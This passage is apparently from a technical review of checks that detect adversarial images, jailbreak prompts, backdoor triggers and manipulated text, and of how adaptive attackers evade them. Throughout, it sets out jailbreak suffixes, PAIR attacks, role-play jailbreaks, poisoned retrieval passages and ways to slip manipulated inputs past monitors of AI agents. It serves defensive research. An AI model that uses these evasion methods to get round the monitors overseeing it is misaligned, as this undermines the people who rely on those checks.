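Someone who makes a picture with an open model already has the model's autoencoder and can run either attack. The main tests of RDD used only the image score. The AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. The exact budget at which this happens is uncertain because the tests used so few pictures, but AUROC clearly declined for every detector and generator.

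HFI was somewhat more robust than AEROBLADE, and RDD was more robust than both, but their corrections did not stop the attack. One likely reason is that blurring removes much of the perturbation, so the error that HFI subtracts stays low while the error of the unblurred picture rises. The subtraction therefore preserves most of the increase.

Using several autoencoders did not give enough protection, because an attack on one also raised the errors of the others. Detection with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder held up best. Light JPEG compression slightly weakened the attacks, but stronger compression made detection worse again. The pixel attack was more effective than the latent attack but easier to see. At 3/255, the altered picture's LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38 for the pixel attack and 0.24 for the latent attack.

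### When the attack gives itself away

By contrast, the attack made pictures easier to detect with RDD's latent score. Demchenko and colleagues tested the score on 100 Midjourney pictures, using Stable Diffusion 2 as the diffusion model. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 with little or no perturbation and rose as the perturbations grew.

The reason is that the latent score uses the error with the opposite sign, so a large error counts as evidence that a picture is generated. Choi and colleagues designed the score for pictures from other kinds of generators, whose codes tend to differ from those the diffusion model was trained on. Diffusion models train on codes of real images, so the model should remove noise fairly well from a photograph's code and badly from a code unlike its training data. The attacks raise the autoencoder's error, but they also make the code less like the training data, which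 raises the latent score's error too.

Adding the latent score improved RDD's overall result considerably against the latent attack but much less against the pixel attack. Neither attack was designed to keep the latent score normal, so both were oblivious to this score. An adaptive attacker could add a term for the latent score to the objective, as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet's detectors. The attacker would have to raise one error while keeping another low, which is harder than just raising one.

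### Raising the error and keeping it low

That harder task is closer to evading a monitor that has a reconstruction check. An attacker can hide a generated picture from AEROBLADE just by raising the picture's reconstruction error above the threshold, but evading the monitor requires changing the monitor's verdict while keeping the input's error below the check's threshold.

The flat-subspace autoencoder shows why raising an error takes less knowledge than lowering it. Suppose a generated picture has an error of 1, a photograph has an error of 3, and the detector's threshold is 2. Almost all of a random perturbation is perpendicular to the subspace, and it is usually unrelated to the existing error. A random perturbation of length s therefore changes an error r to about

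√(r² + s²)

Random noise of length 1.8 is enough to raise the generated picture's reconstruction error above the threshold, but adding noise to the photograph only raises its error further. To lower the photograph's error, the attacker has to know the error's direction. An attacker who knows the direction can move either image across the threshold with a change of length just over 1.

This fits the transfer results for AEROBLADE. A perturbation made for another detector may not match the error that AEROBLADE measures, in which case it will tend to raise the error whatever the attacker intended. AEROBLADE would then label everything real, which gives exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced test. (The transferred perturbations weren't equivalent to random noise, though. On FLUX, DIRE and LaRE² kept about 85% and 75% accuracy under random noise of up to 8/255.)

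Jiang and colleagues point out another asymmetry in AEROBLADE. An attacker can't lower an error below zero, so ρ can't exceed 1 when a photograph's error falls, but it has no upper limit when a generated picture's error rises. The table separates AEROBLADE's results by direction.

| Experiment | Raising a generated picture's error | Lowering a photograph's error |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, full knowledge, 8/255 | Almost always succeeded | Almost always succeeded |
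| Jiang and colleagues, transfer from DIRE or LaRE² | Probably almost always succeeded | Probably almost never succeeded |
| Demchenko and colleagues, 3/255 to 4/255 | AUROC of about 0.5 or below | Not tested |

The results of Demchenko and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker could get a manipulated input past a monitor's reconstruction check. They are more relevant to whether an attacker could cause false alarms. An attacker can trigger such a check by raising the reconstruction error of a harmless screenshot, and these experiments suggest that a faint perturbation could do this, even if the attacker has only an autoencoder similar to the monitor's.

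An attacker with full knowledge could push almost any photograph's error below AEROBLADE's threshold, which is the most relevant result for evasion. This was easier than evading a reconstruction check on a monitor in one way, because the attacker didn't also have to change a monitor's verdict. It was harder in another way, because the photographs started above the threshold. An unaltered harmful input will often start below a monitor's threshold, so the attacker only has to keep the error from rising too far. The attack on MagNet is still more direct evidence, because it passed the reconstruction check and changed the verdict at the same time.

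Some manipulation lowers the reconstruction error even when it isn't designed to fool the check. Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill in rectangular areas of real photographs, then mapped the error across each picture. The filled areas stood out because their error was clearly lower, especially where the picture was detailed. If someone altered a screenshot this way before a monitor read it, a check that used a similar autoencoder and flagged only large errors could rate the altered area as more normal than its surroundings.

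## Three recent checks tested against adaptive attackers

The detectors of AI-generated images failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Three other recent checks withstood adaptive attacks, according to their developers, who ran the attacks themselves. One check guards models that describe images in words, one guards robots that predict the near future before acting, and one screens for images that activate a hidden fault in an image encoder. All three tests were small. It also matters in each case whether evading the check forced an attacker to abandon the attack or only to work harder.

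### Redrawing an image from its caption

Fares and colleagues designed MirrorCheck for *vision-language models*, which take an image as input and respond in text. An attacker might change a photograph of a street so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the model describes a bowl of fruit. MirrorCheck tests the description in three steps:

- the guarded model writes a caption t for the image x;
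- a text-to-image model G draws a new picture G(t) from the caption;
- an image encoder I turns both pictures into feature vectors, and the check compares them.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

S(x) = cos(I(x), I(G(t)))

MirrorCheck flags the image if S(x) is below a threshold. Fares and colleagues point out that the captioning model and the text-to-image model together form an autoencoder whose code is a sentence. Because only the caption passes between the two models, a faint perturbation can affect the generated image only by changing the caption, and then the generated image shows the wrong thing. The design resembles the checks that rebuild an image from its predicted class, but a caption is much more specific than a class label.

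It also limits MirrorCheck to catching manipulation that makes the description wrong. If someone plants a written instruction in a screenshot and the model describes the screenshot correctly, the drawing will probably match and the image will pass.

Fares and colleagues tested it on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked images at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the version with random choices (described below) and of CIDER, a related check. It gives a range of accuracies where they ran several attacks on a model.

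| Guarded model | MirrorCheck | CIDER |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.95–0.98 | 0.80–0.84 |
| BLIP | 0.93–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.90–0.92 | 0.79–0.83 |
| LLaVA | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenFlamingo | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

MirrorCheck did very well on the first four models but poorly on MiniGPT-4, where the version without random choices scored 0.66. In one typical setting, the average similarity fell from 0.72 on normal images to 0.50 on attacked ones for UniDiffuser, but only from 0.65 to 0.57 for MiniGPT-4. CIDER and two other rivals reached 0.85 on MiniGPT-4, so the attacks on it were at least partly detectable. The attack may still have changed MiniGPT-4's descriptions less, in which case some of the images MirrorCheck missed were hardly successful attacks.

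The check also raises many false alarms, which the accuracy figures don't show. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which requires examples of attacked images. The version without random choices, protecting UniDiffuser and averaging the scores of five encoders, wrongly flagged 13% of normal images in one test and 10.5% in another, too many for most monitors. Fares and colleagues report that performance improves as the share of normal images rises to 99.9%, but accuracy means little when attacks are that rare, because a check that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

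The check is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. A monitor that receives a million images a day would need about 174 processors running constantly. Drawing the picture in 10 denoising steps instead of 50 cuts the time to 1.2 seconds, with what the researchers call a small loss in detection.

An operator could also run a slow check only on images that a faster one flags. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a defence that does this. It first tests whether an image's features stay nearly the same after cropping, blurring or compression. About 95% of normal images pass and take 1.9 seconds each, compared with 1.8 seconds with no defence. Images that go through every stage take 22.9 seconds.

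### CIDER and the link between image and question

CIDER addresses *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied images that attackers had optimised for this purpose. They found that the features of such an image tend to be closer to those of the harmful request than a normal image's features are. The closeness varies too much between requests to serve as a score, so CIDER measures how much of it disappears when a diffusion model removes noise from the image:

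cos(E_text, E_image) − cos(E_text, E_denoised)

Here E_text, E_image and E_denoised are the feature vectors of the request, the original image and the denoised image. CIDER repeats the comparison at several stages of denoising and flags the image if the drop exceeds the threshold at any of them. Unlike MirrorCheck, which makes its copy from the guarded model's caption, CIDER makes its copy from the image itself, so its detection rate doesn't depend on which model it guards.

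Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. CIDER then detected about 80% of 800 pairs of an attacked image and a harmful request. The pairs combine 160 requests with what appear to be only five attacked images, so the result depends heavily on how typical those five are.

They also found that denoising weakened the link between the attacked images and the requests, but many of the denoised images still jailbroke the model. This suggests that an attacker might be able to evade the check by finding an image that jailbreaks the model with a link so weak that losing it wouldn't trigger the alarm.

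### Random encoders and two adaptive attacks

Fares and colleagues added randomness to MirrorCheck to make it harder to attack. For each image, the check randomly picks one text-to-image model from a small collection and up to ten image encoders from a larger one. It also adds a little single-use random noise to the encoders' parameters. An attacker can't know in advance which encoders the check will use, so the altered image has to fool most of them.

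They argue that an attacker faces contradictory requirements. The altered image has to move far from its original meaning to change the caption, but stay close to the picture that the caption describes to match the drawing. This argument assumes that the check's encoders still recognise the original content.

If the encoders read the altered image correctly, the attacker can raise the similarity only by letting the caption become correct again, which gives up the attack. But with more effort, the attacker could get the encoders to misread the image in the same way as the guarded model. If the caption says "a bowl of fruit" and the encoders also find fruit in the altered street scene, the drawing matches and the image passes with the wrong caption.

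One of the researchers' own results shows that this can happen without an adaptive attack. They attacked UniDiffuser with an ordinary method and used a single encoder, ViT-B/32, for the comparison. Attacked images had an average similarity of 0.81 to their drawings, while normal images had 0.75. The check was right in 37% of cases, worse than guessing, probably because the attack had been optimised against the same encoder or a very similar one. The other four encoders still detected most of the attacks, which is the main argument for using several.

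For the adaptive test, Fares and colleagues used ten image-target pairs. They assumed an attacker who knew the guarded model, all ten encoders and the rest of the check, and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The attacker wanted the model to give the target description and the altered image to resemble its drawing, on average across all the encoders.

Accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the two lower levels of parameter noise, and it exceeded 98% at every level with seven or more. At the highest noise level, it rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. If these results are taken at face value, the attacker almost never changed the description while still matching the drawing.

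Another test, in the paper's appendix, gives less favourable results. The check used between one and five encoders, and the attacker tried to make the altered image resemble both a picture of the target caption and its own drawing. The table shows the results when the attacker knew every encoder. The last column gives the similarity between the target caption and the one the model wrote. For an ordinary attack, this similarity was 0.73.

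| Encoders in the check | Accuracy without parameter noise | Accuracy with parameter noise | Similarity to the target caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Fares and colleagues describe these accuracies as high, but random guessing would score 0.50. If half of the test images were normal, as in the main experiments, an accuracy of 0.75 would mean that up to half of the attacks went undetected. Accuracy was somewhat higher, between 0.80 and 0.90, when the attacker did not know two of the encoders.

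Attacks that evaded the check produced captions less similar to the target than ordinary attacks did. With four encoders, the similarity fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. Even a fall to 0.60 is hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated captions would be. The attacker seems to have given up part of the goal, but there is no sign that the check forced a choice between success and evasion.

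The two tests differ in several ways, so the gap between 98% and 75% has more than one possible cause. More encoders and a random choice among them probably help. But with five encoders, the appendix attack did better than the attack in the main test, which suggests that the main test did not use the strongest attack available. Both attacks also had to use an approximation to get around the caption, because gradients don't pass through words. Approximate gradients had already made diffusion purification look much stronger than it was.

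### How little ten attacks can establish

Even if every attack in a test fails, a small test leaves room for a high success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and n independent attempts all fail. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent attacks, all of which failed | Upper limit for the true success rate |
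|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failed attacks are therefore compatible with a success rate of about 26%. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run about 300 attacks and see them all fail.

Fares and colleagues averaged their results over three runs with different random seeds, which reduces the uncertainty due to the check's own randomness. But the runs used the same ten pairs of images and targets, so they are not independent attacks and don't show how other pairs would have turned out.

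The formula also applies only to the attack that the testers ran. Lee and Kim used a better attack on diffusion purification, and their results differed from the original ones by more than 20 points. Both sets of results came from hundreds of images, and a larger sample in the original tests would only have given a more precise estimate for the weaker attack.

### Corrupted predictions in robots

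*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) studies robots controlled by a *world-action model*. Such a model predicts the next few moments from the current camera image. The prediction is a sequence of internal feature vectors, and the robot's next movement can depend on it. Other components may use the prediction too. For example, a safety gate could stop the robot if the prediction shows a collision. That gate is a monitor, and an attacker can change its input by changing the camera image.

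The researchers measured the damage by comparing the prediction z′ from the altered image with the prediction z from the original:

corruption = 1 − cos(z′, z)

In tests on a model called LingBot-VA, an optimised change to the image corrupted the prediction about 60 times as much as random noise of the same size at the smallest size tested, and about 20 times as much at a medium size.

Their check, called *denoiser self-consistency*, uses the model's own denoiser, which learned what natural futures look like. The check adds a little noise to the predicted future and measures how large a correction the denoiser computes. It treats a large correction as a sign that the prediction is unnatural. This works like a reconstruction check, except that it uses the correction without producing the finished copy and doesn't need the original image for comparison.

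The AUROC was 0.89 at a budget of 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.2 and 0.4. At a 5% false positive rate, the check detected 62% of attacks at a budget of 0.1 and all attacks at the two larger budgets. These budgets are large. A change of 0.2 is more than three times the common limit of 8/255 even if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the corrupted predictions showed smeared and duplicated objects.

For the adaptive test, the attacker wanted high corruption and a low detector score s, so the objective to minimise was

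−corruption + λ · s(z′)

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding detection. The results come from four robot tasks. Unaltered predictions had an average detector score of 0.369.

| λ | AUROC | Corruption | Share of corruption kept | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.279 | 100% | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.345 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.337 |

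An attacker can escape detection while keeping more than half of the corruption. Chen, Ji and Guo conclude that escaping requires giving up the corruption, which fits the last row, where less than a quarter of it remains. But at λ = 2, the attacked predictions already scored as more normal than the unaltered ones, and 56% of the corruption remained. The AUROC reaches 0.5 somewhere between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, so an attacker aiming for that point would probably keep between 56% and 86% of the corruption.

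The average corruption of 0.156 also exceeds the study's own threshold for damage. In one experiment, the researchers counted a prediction as untrustworthy if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.9, which means a corruption above 0.1. Evading the check reduced the corruption this attacker could cause, and whether enough remained depends on what the attacker wanted to achieve.

The researchers also support their conclusion with a general argument that natural futures form a manifold, so corrupting a prediction means pushing it off the manifold, where the denoiser detects it. However, they measure corruption by distance from the original prediction, not from the manifold. A prediction in which the robot drops the cup can be just as natural as one in which it keeps hold of the cup. An attacker can therefore cause damage by moving the prediction from one natural future to another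 without leaving the manifold, as with changes along the flat subspace that an autoencoder copies perfectly.

Whether attackers can do this depends on how far they need to move the prediction. The attack covered about half the distance to the future predicted for the same scene under a different instruction, and it fooled a verifier in all five trials. When the target was an entirely different scene, it covered about a fifth of the distance and fooled the verifier in none of eight trials. With only eight trials, the true success rate could be as high as 31%, but the decoded pictures also still showed the original scene, so precise control seems hard.

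It is unclear how much harm the corruption does in practice. An independent classifier misidentified the robot's task from the corrupted prediction in only 12% of cases. A robot that kept reacting to its real camera images succeeded in 96.6% of attempts when the predictions were corrupted, compared with 97.8% when they were not.

A different robot model, LaDi-WM, failed badly under attack when it chose its actions by predicting and scoring the outcomes of several options. With an attack budget of only 0.01, it succeeded once in 20 attempts, compared with 14 times under random noise of the same size. The researchers tested the check only on LingBot-VA, at budgets of 0.1 and above, so nobody knows whether it would detect this attack. Even a check that worked perfectly on the scored options might not have prevented the failures. In a follow-up test with a larger budget, the robot did as well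 as normal when only the scoring step received the altered image, and failed every time when only the execution step did.

In the study's pilot with three cases, a safety gate based on the denoiser had an AUROC of 1.00, but with 179 cases the AUROC was 0.771. The pilot was too small to be reliable, since even a random score would perfectly separate three normal inputs from three attacked ones once in 20 times. Attackers could also use the gate to stop the robot. Attacks on the gate reduced the share of tasks that the robot completed by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the false positive rate the gate allowed.

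### Redrawing an image from a suspect encoder

DEFUSE checks for *backdoors*. A backdoored image encoder works normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it gives the image the features of something the attacker chose. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the encoder's training or its training data. Adding the trigger to an image then changes how every system that uses the encoder interprets that image.

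Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, trained a diffusion model to draw an image from the suspect encoder's features alone. If the trigger makes the encoder represent a dog as a banana, the drawing shows a banana or something meaningless. DEFUSE then compares the original with the drawing, using a separate, trusted encoder called DINOv2:

s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(G(f(x))))

Here f is the suspect encoder, G is the diffusion model and φ is the trusted encoder. The check has the same structure as MirrorCheck, but uses a feature vector in place of the caption. A low score means the image may contain a trigger.

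The check had to compare meaning because the encoder's features leave out the details needed to reproduce an image pixel by pixel. On three kinds of backdoor, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.74 with squared pixel differences and between 0.90 and 1.00 with DINOv2. An earlier check, DeDe, improved its copies by giving the decoder parts of the original image along with the features. According to Chen, Gui and colleagues, the decoder relied on those parts and made little use of the suspect features. With a very small trigger, DeDe's copies looked almost the same as the originals and its AUROC fell to 0.82, although the backdoor still worked 96% of the time.

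Across seven kinds of backdoor, DEFUSE detected 76% to 98% of the images with triggers, and 77% to 92% of its alarms were correct. If half the test images had triggers, these figures imply false positive rates of roughly 8% to 23%. In a harder test, only 1% of images had triggers and each defence could remove up to 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 39% to 93% of the images with triggers in the four cases reported. Training an additional classifier to recognise these images, using 10,000 clean ones, raised this to at least 99.8%.

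Normal images can also score low. The lowest-scoring ones tended to show crowded scenes, several objects, or text and symbols. Screenshots usually contain all of these, so this kind of check might raise many false alarms for an AI agent that operates a browser.

In the adaptive test, an attacker changed each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the MirrorCheck test, to make the drawing more similar to the original. On 50 images, the AUROC fell to 0.78. When Chen, Gui and colleagues added random noise to the attacked images before running the check, the AUROC rose back to 0.90. If the test compared 50 attacked images with 50 normal ones, the 0.78 figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

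The researchers conclude that DEFUSE withstands adaptive attackers, but their experiment doesn't show whether an attacker can evade the check and keep the backdoor working. The attacker optimised only for similarity. The changes may have raised it by disabling the trigger, so that the suspect encoder recognised the dog again. In that case, the images the check missed were harmless. Or the changes may have made the trusted encoder find a banana in the picture too, in which case the backdoor still worked and the check failed. The researchers report the similarity scores but not how often the backdoor still worked on the altered images, which would distinguish the two cases.

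The recovery to 0.90 was measured against an attacker who knew only part of the defence and did not expect the added noise. An attacker who expected it could prepare by averaging over many possible draws of the noise, as in the attacks on diffusion purification.

### When the attacker expects the defence

An experiment by Kadvil and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They tested an attack designed to survive cropping, and scored captions by their similarity to correct ones. On the LLaVA model, the score averaged 0.722 for normal images, and the attack lowered it to 0.360 without a defence. A version of VALD that used only cropping gave no protection, leaving the score at 0.359. A version that used only blurring, which the attack was not designed to survive, restored it to 0.707. The full mixture of changes reached 0.673, but no attack in this comparison was designed to survive the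 whole mixture.

A detector that doesn't use reconstruction also lost much of its accuracy when attacks were designed to evade it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly an image's features match a fixed set of text prompts. In tests with one image encoder, two datasets and three kinds of attack, their detector had AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00, but these fell to between 0.77 and 0.86 when they also optimised the attacks against the detector. Four older detectors did worse in the adaptive test. DEFUSE's 0.78 under attack is close to the newer detector's adaptive results, so the perfect or nearly perfect scores from the smallest tests look less typical.

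Independent researchers have used MirrorCheck and CIDER, but mainly to compare with their own detectors. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) both tested the two checks on jailbreaks. CIDER was built to detect jailbreaks, but MirrorCheck was built to catch wrong descriptions, which a jailbreak image doesn't have to cause. The 2026 paper notes that MirrorCheck has no public official code, so its researchers rebuilt the check from the published description.

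No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on MirrorCheck, DEFUSE or the robot check. All the evidence that the checks resist such attacks comes from their developers, who had less reason than a rival to keep improving an attack that had failed. Meng and Chen's tests also suggested that MagNet would withstand a grey-box attacker, but Carlini and Wagner later defeated it with a stronger attack.

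## Text and internal activations: what a round trip can test

Most monitors of AI agents read language rather than images. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them.

An attacker can change an image's colour values too slightly for people to see, but the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole character or word. Text attacks rarely have to be invisible, though, because people don't usually check what a language model reads. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore limited the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. Their attacker could run language models up to 513,000 times and write as much text as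 the model accepts.

### Perplexity filters

The usual substitute for reconstruction error in text is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. The model reads the passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token wᵢ, based on the tokens before it. For a passage of n tokens,

PPL(w) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

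If every token in a four-token sentence has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If the last token has a probability of 1/10,000 instead, the perplexity rises to about 56. A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, so it checks likelihood, adjusted for length.

Averaging over a long passage can hide a short attack. Suppose an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, to a passage of ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/10. The perplexity of the whole is 316 if there are 20 ordinary tokens, but only 20 if there are 180. A *windowed* filter avoids this by computing perplexity over short stretches. A window of ten gibberish tokens has a perplexity of 10,000 however long the passage is.

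In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed detecting attacks on language models by their perplexity, and Jain and colleagues tested such filters against an attack by Zou and colleagues. The attack appends a suffix of 20 optimised tokens to a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, but it got one model, Vicuna, to comply 79% of the time. Jain and colleagues set the filters' threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of harmful requests without suffixes. At most 1% of the attacked prompts for any of five models passed the filter that scored the whole prompt, and none passed the one that scored it in windows.

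On average, the ordinary filter also flagged 6.3% of normal instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many normal requests untenable, but thought the filter could still be useful for sending suspicious prompts to other defences.

Jain and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker, who searched for a suffix that made the model comply and had low perplexity. When the attacker gave perplexity a weight of 10%, the prompts almost always passed the ordinary filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the suffix no longer helped the attacker. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens worked better, with 52% of attacks succeeding on the model and 32% passing the windowed filter. An image attacker would probably have fooled the model and passed the filter easily, as the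 attack on MagNet did. Jain and colleagues attributed this difference between text and images to weak existing methods for optimising text, and warned that better ones might appear.

### Gibberish and fluent manipulation

Perplexity filters work well against gibberish for a mathematical reason. Suppose manipulated text consists of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The log ratio between a passage's probability under the language model and its probability under random drawing is

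n (log V − log PPL(w))

For passages of the same length, a low ratio therefore means a high perplexity. A perplexity filter is a likelihood-ratio test whose background model is random typing, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for this comparison. In the same paper's experiment, it separated 128 optimised strings from real chatbot queries almost perfectly. (The strings were not attacks but secret queries that let a model's owner recognise a stolen copy.)

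Perplexity has no such advantage when the manipulated text is also fluent. It also doesn't measure how much a change matters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences with their perplexity under the small language model GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

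A filter with a threshold of 500 would flag the harmless typo and accept the sentence with the opposite meaning.

Tests on more natural attacks show the same weakness. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) studied false passages planted in a database that a language model consults. GPT-4 wrote part of each passage, and any perplexity threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts. *Someone Hid It* (2026) compared manipulated documents with collections of about 50,000 normal ones. Manipulation raised a document's perplexity, but never above the highest value in the collection, and most manipulated documents stayed below the 100th highest. Removing the 100 highest-perplexity documents, a false positive rate of about 0.2%, would therefore miss most of the manipulated ones. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that strict perplexity thresholds were also less effective against natural-looking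 entries in an agent's memory, unless the operator accepted a noticeable loss of usefulness.

People have trouble spotting fluent manipulation too. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks looked for answers manipulated to get a better score from an AI judge. They flagged 95% to 100% of answers with formulaic insertions, such as appeals to authority. When the attack instead tuned the whole answer to raise its score, they flagged only 14%, hardly more than the 12% of untouched answers they flagged by mistake.

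Some manipulated text is not unusual in any way. "Please send a copy of the invoice to the address below" could come from a colleague or from an attacker, and a check that reads only this sentence must give it the same score in both cases. More generally, let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of manipulated ones. For any check with detection rate D and false positive rate F,

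D − F ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a check with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 11% of the manipulated inputs. This limit applies to reconstruction checks as well as perplexity filters, and a better generative model can't remove it.

A check can increase the distance by reading more context. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on normal system logs and computes the perplexity of each new entry given earlier ones. Similarly, a request to forward invoices might be ordinary in an inbox but surprising in the middle of a hotel review. The method assumes that attacks differ from normal activity in vocabulary, syntax or the order of events. This may often hold for logs, which record what a program did. But someone who plants an instruction in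 a web page can also write the paragraphs before it so that it follows naturally.

### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues describe paraphrasing as the natural text counterpart of defences that encode and decode images. A language model rewrites the prompt in other words, and the protected model receives only the rewritten version. This purifies the input, as MagNet's reformer does. The paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact tokens on which an optimised suffix depends. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests when ChatGPT did the rewriting.

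| Model | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. It helped little on Alpaca, which usually complies with harmful requests even without the suffix. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves any manipulation that works through meaning.

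A check that compares a monitor's verdicts on the original and the paraphrase would have the same problem. It could catch an optimised suffix, because paraphrasing should remove the suffix's effect. But a fluent false explanation for a suspicious action would probably mislead the monitor both times, so the check would miss it.

Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to normal requests by about 10% on one benchmark. It isn't secure against a white-box attacker, who knows the paraphraser's parameters. Jain and colleagues found a string of gibberish that made a paraphrasing model output all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial prompt. They expected this to be much harder without knowing the parameters.

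### Guessing the prompt from the response

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the model's response, because an attacker controls it less directly than the prompt. Their method, *back-translation*, works as follows:

- The protected model M answers the prompt with a response O. If O is a refusal, the process ends there.
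- A second language model guesses what request would have produced O. If several are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
- M answers the guessed request S′. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt as well. Otherwise the user receives O.

In one example, the attacker cast the model as a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century. The second model used the response to infer the request "Steal from a high-value target", which the protected model refused. The inferred request left out the role-play because the response contained the plan but not the story around it. MirrorCheck similarly passes only a caption to the next model.

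Back-translation also has a counterpart to reconstruction error, which measures how well the guessed request accounts for the first N tokens of the response:

l = (1/N) Σᵢ log p_M(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

However, the system uses this score in the opposite way from a reconstruction check, which would treat a poor match as suspicious. If l is below a threshold, the system assumes that the guess was wrong and gives the user the original response. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker could exploit it by getting a harmful response that is hard to translate back, such as one in cipher. Raising the threshold from −2 to −1 lowered the share of attacks that failed from 94% to 90%.

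The table shows the share of attacks that failed. In the *PAIR* attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request using the target's replies, so the prompts are fluent.

| Attack | Protected model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Vicuna | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| PAIR, developed without the defence | Vicuna | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, developed against the defence | Vicuna | 8% | 4% | 56% |
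| PAIR, developed without the defence | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 78% | 88% |
| PAIR, developed against the defence | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 64% | 76% |

Paraphrasing gave Vicuna no protection once the attacker could query the defended system. Back-translation did better, but 44% of the attacks still succeeded. On Llama-2, which has had more safety training than Vicuna, the share of failed attacks fell only from 98% to 94%. Back-translation depends on the protected model refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly.

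These figures come from 50 harmful requests, so the 56% has a standard error of about seven points. An attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the response the maximum harmfulness rating of 10, so a response rated 9 counted as a successful defence. Wang and colleagues did not run white-box attacks against the complete system. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that a monitor's measured miss rate depends strongly on which attacks the testers choose.

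The drop in answer quality on normal prompts gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Vicuna's average score on 80 normal prompts fell from 6.80 to 6.34 on a scale from 1 to 10. The defence never alters an answer that it lets through, so the loss should come from wrongful refusals. If each refusal scores 1, about 8% of normal prompts were refused. The same calculation gives between 1% and 2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Back-translation increased the time per normal prompt from 42 to 87 seconds, although stopping the second answer after 20 tokens reduced this to 50 seconds.

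An operator could adapt the method to agents by inferring a task from an agent's actions and comparing it with the user's request. This might expose an injected instruction whose text looks ordinary, because the instruction would make the agent do something the user never asked for.

### Autoencoders for activations

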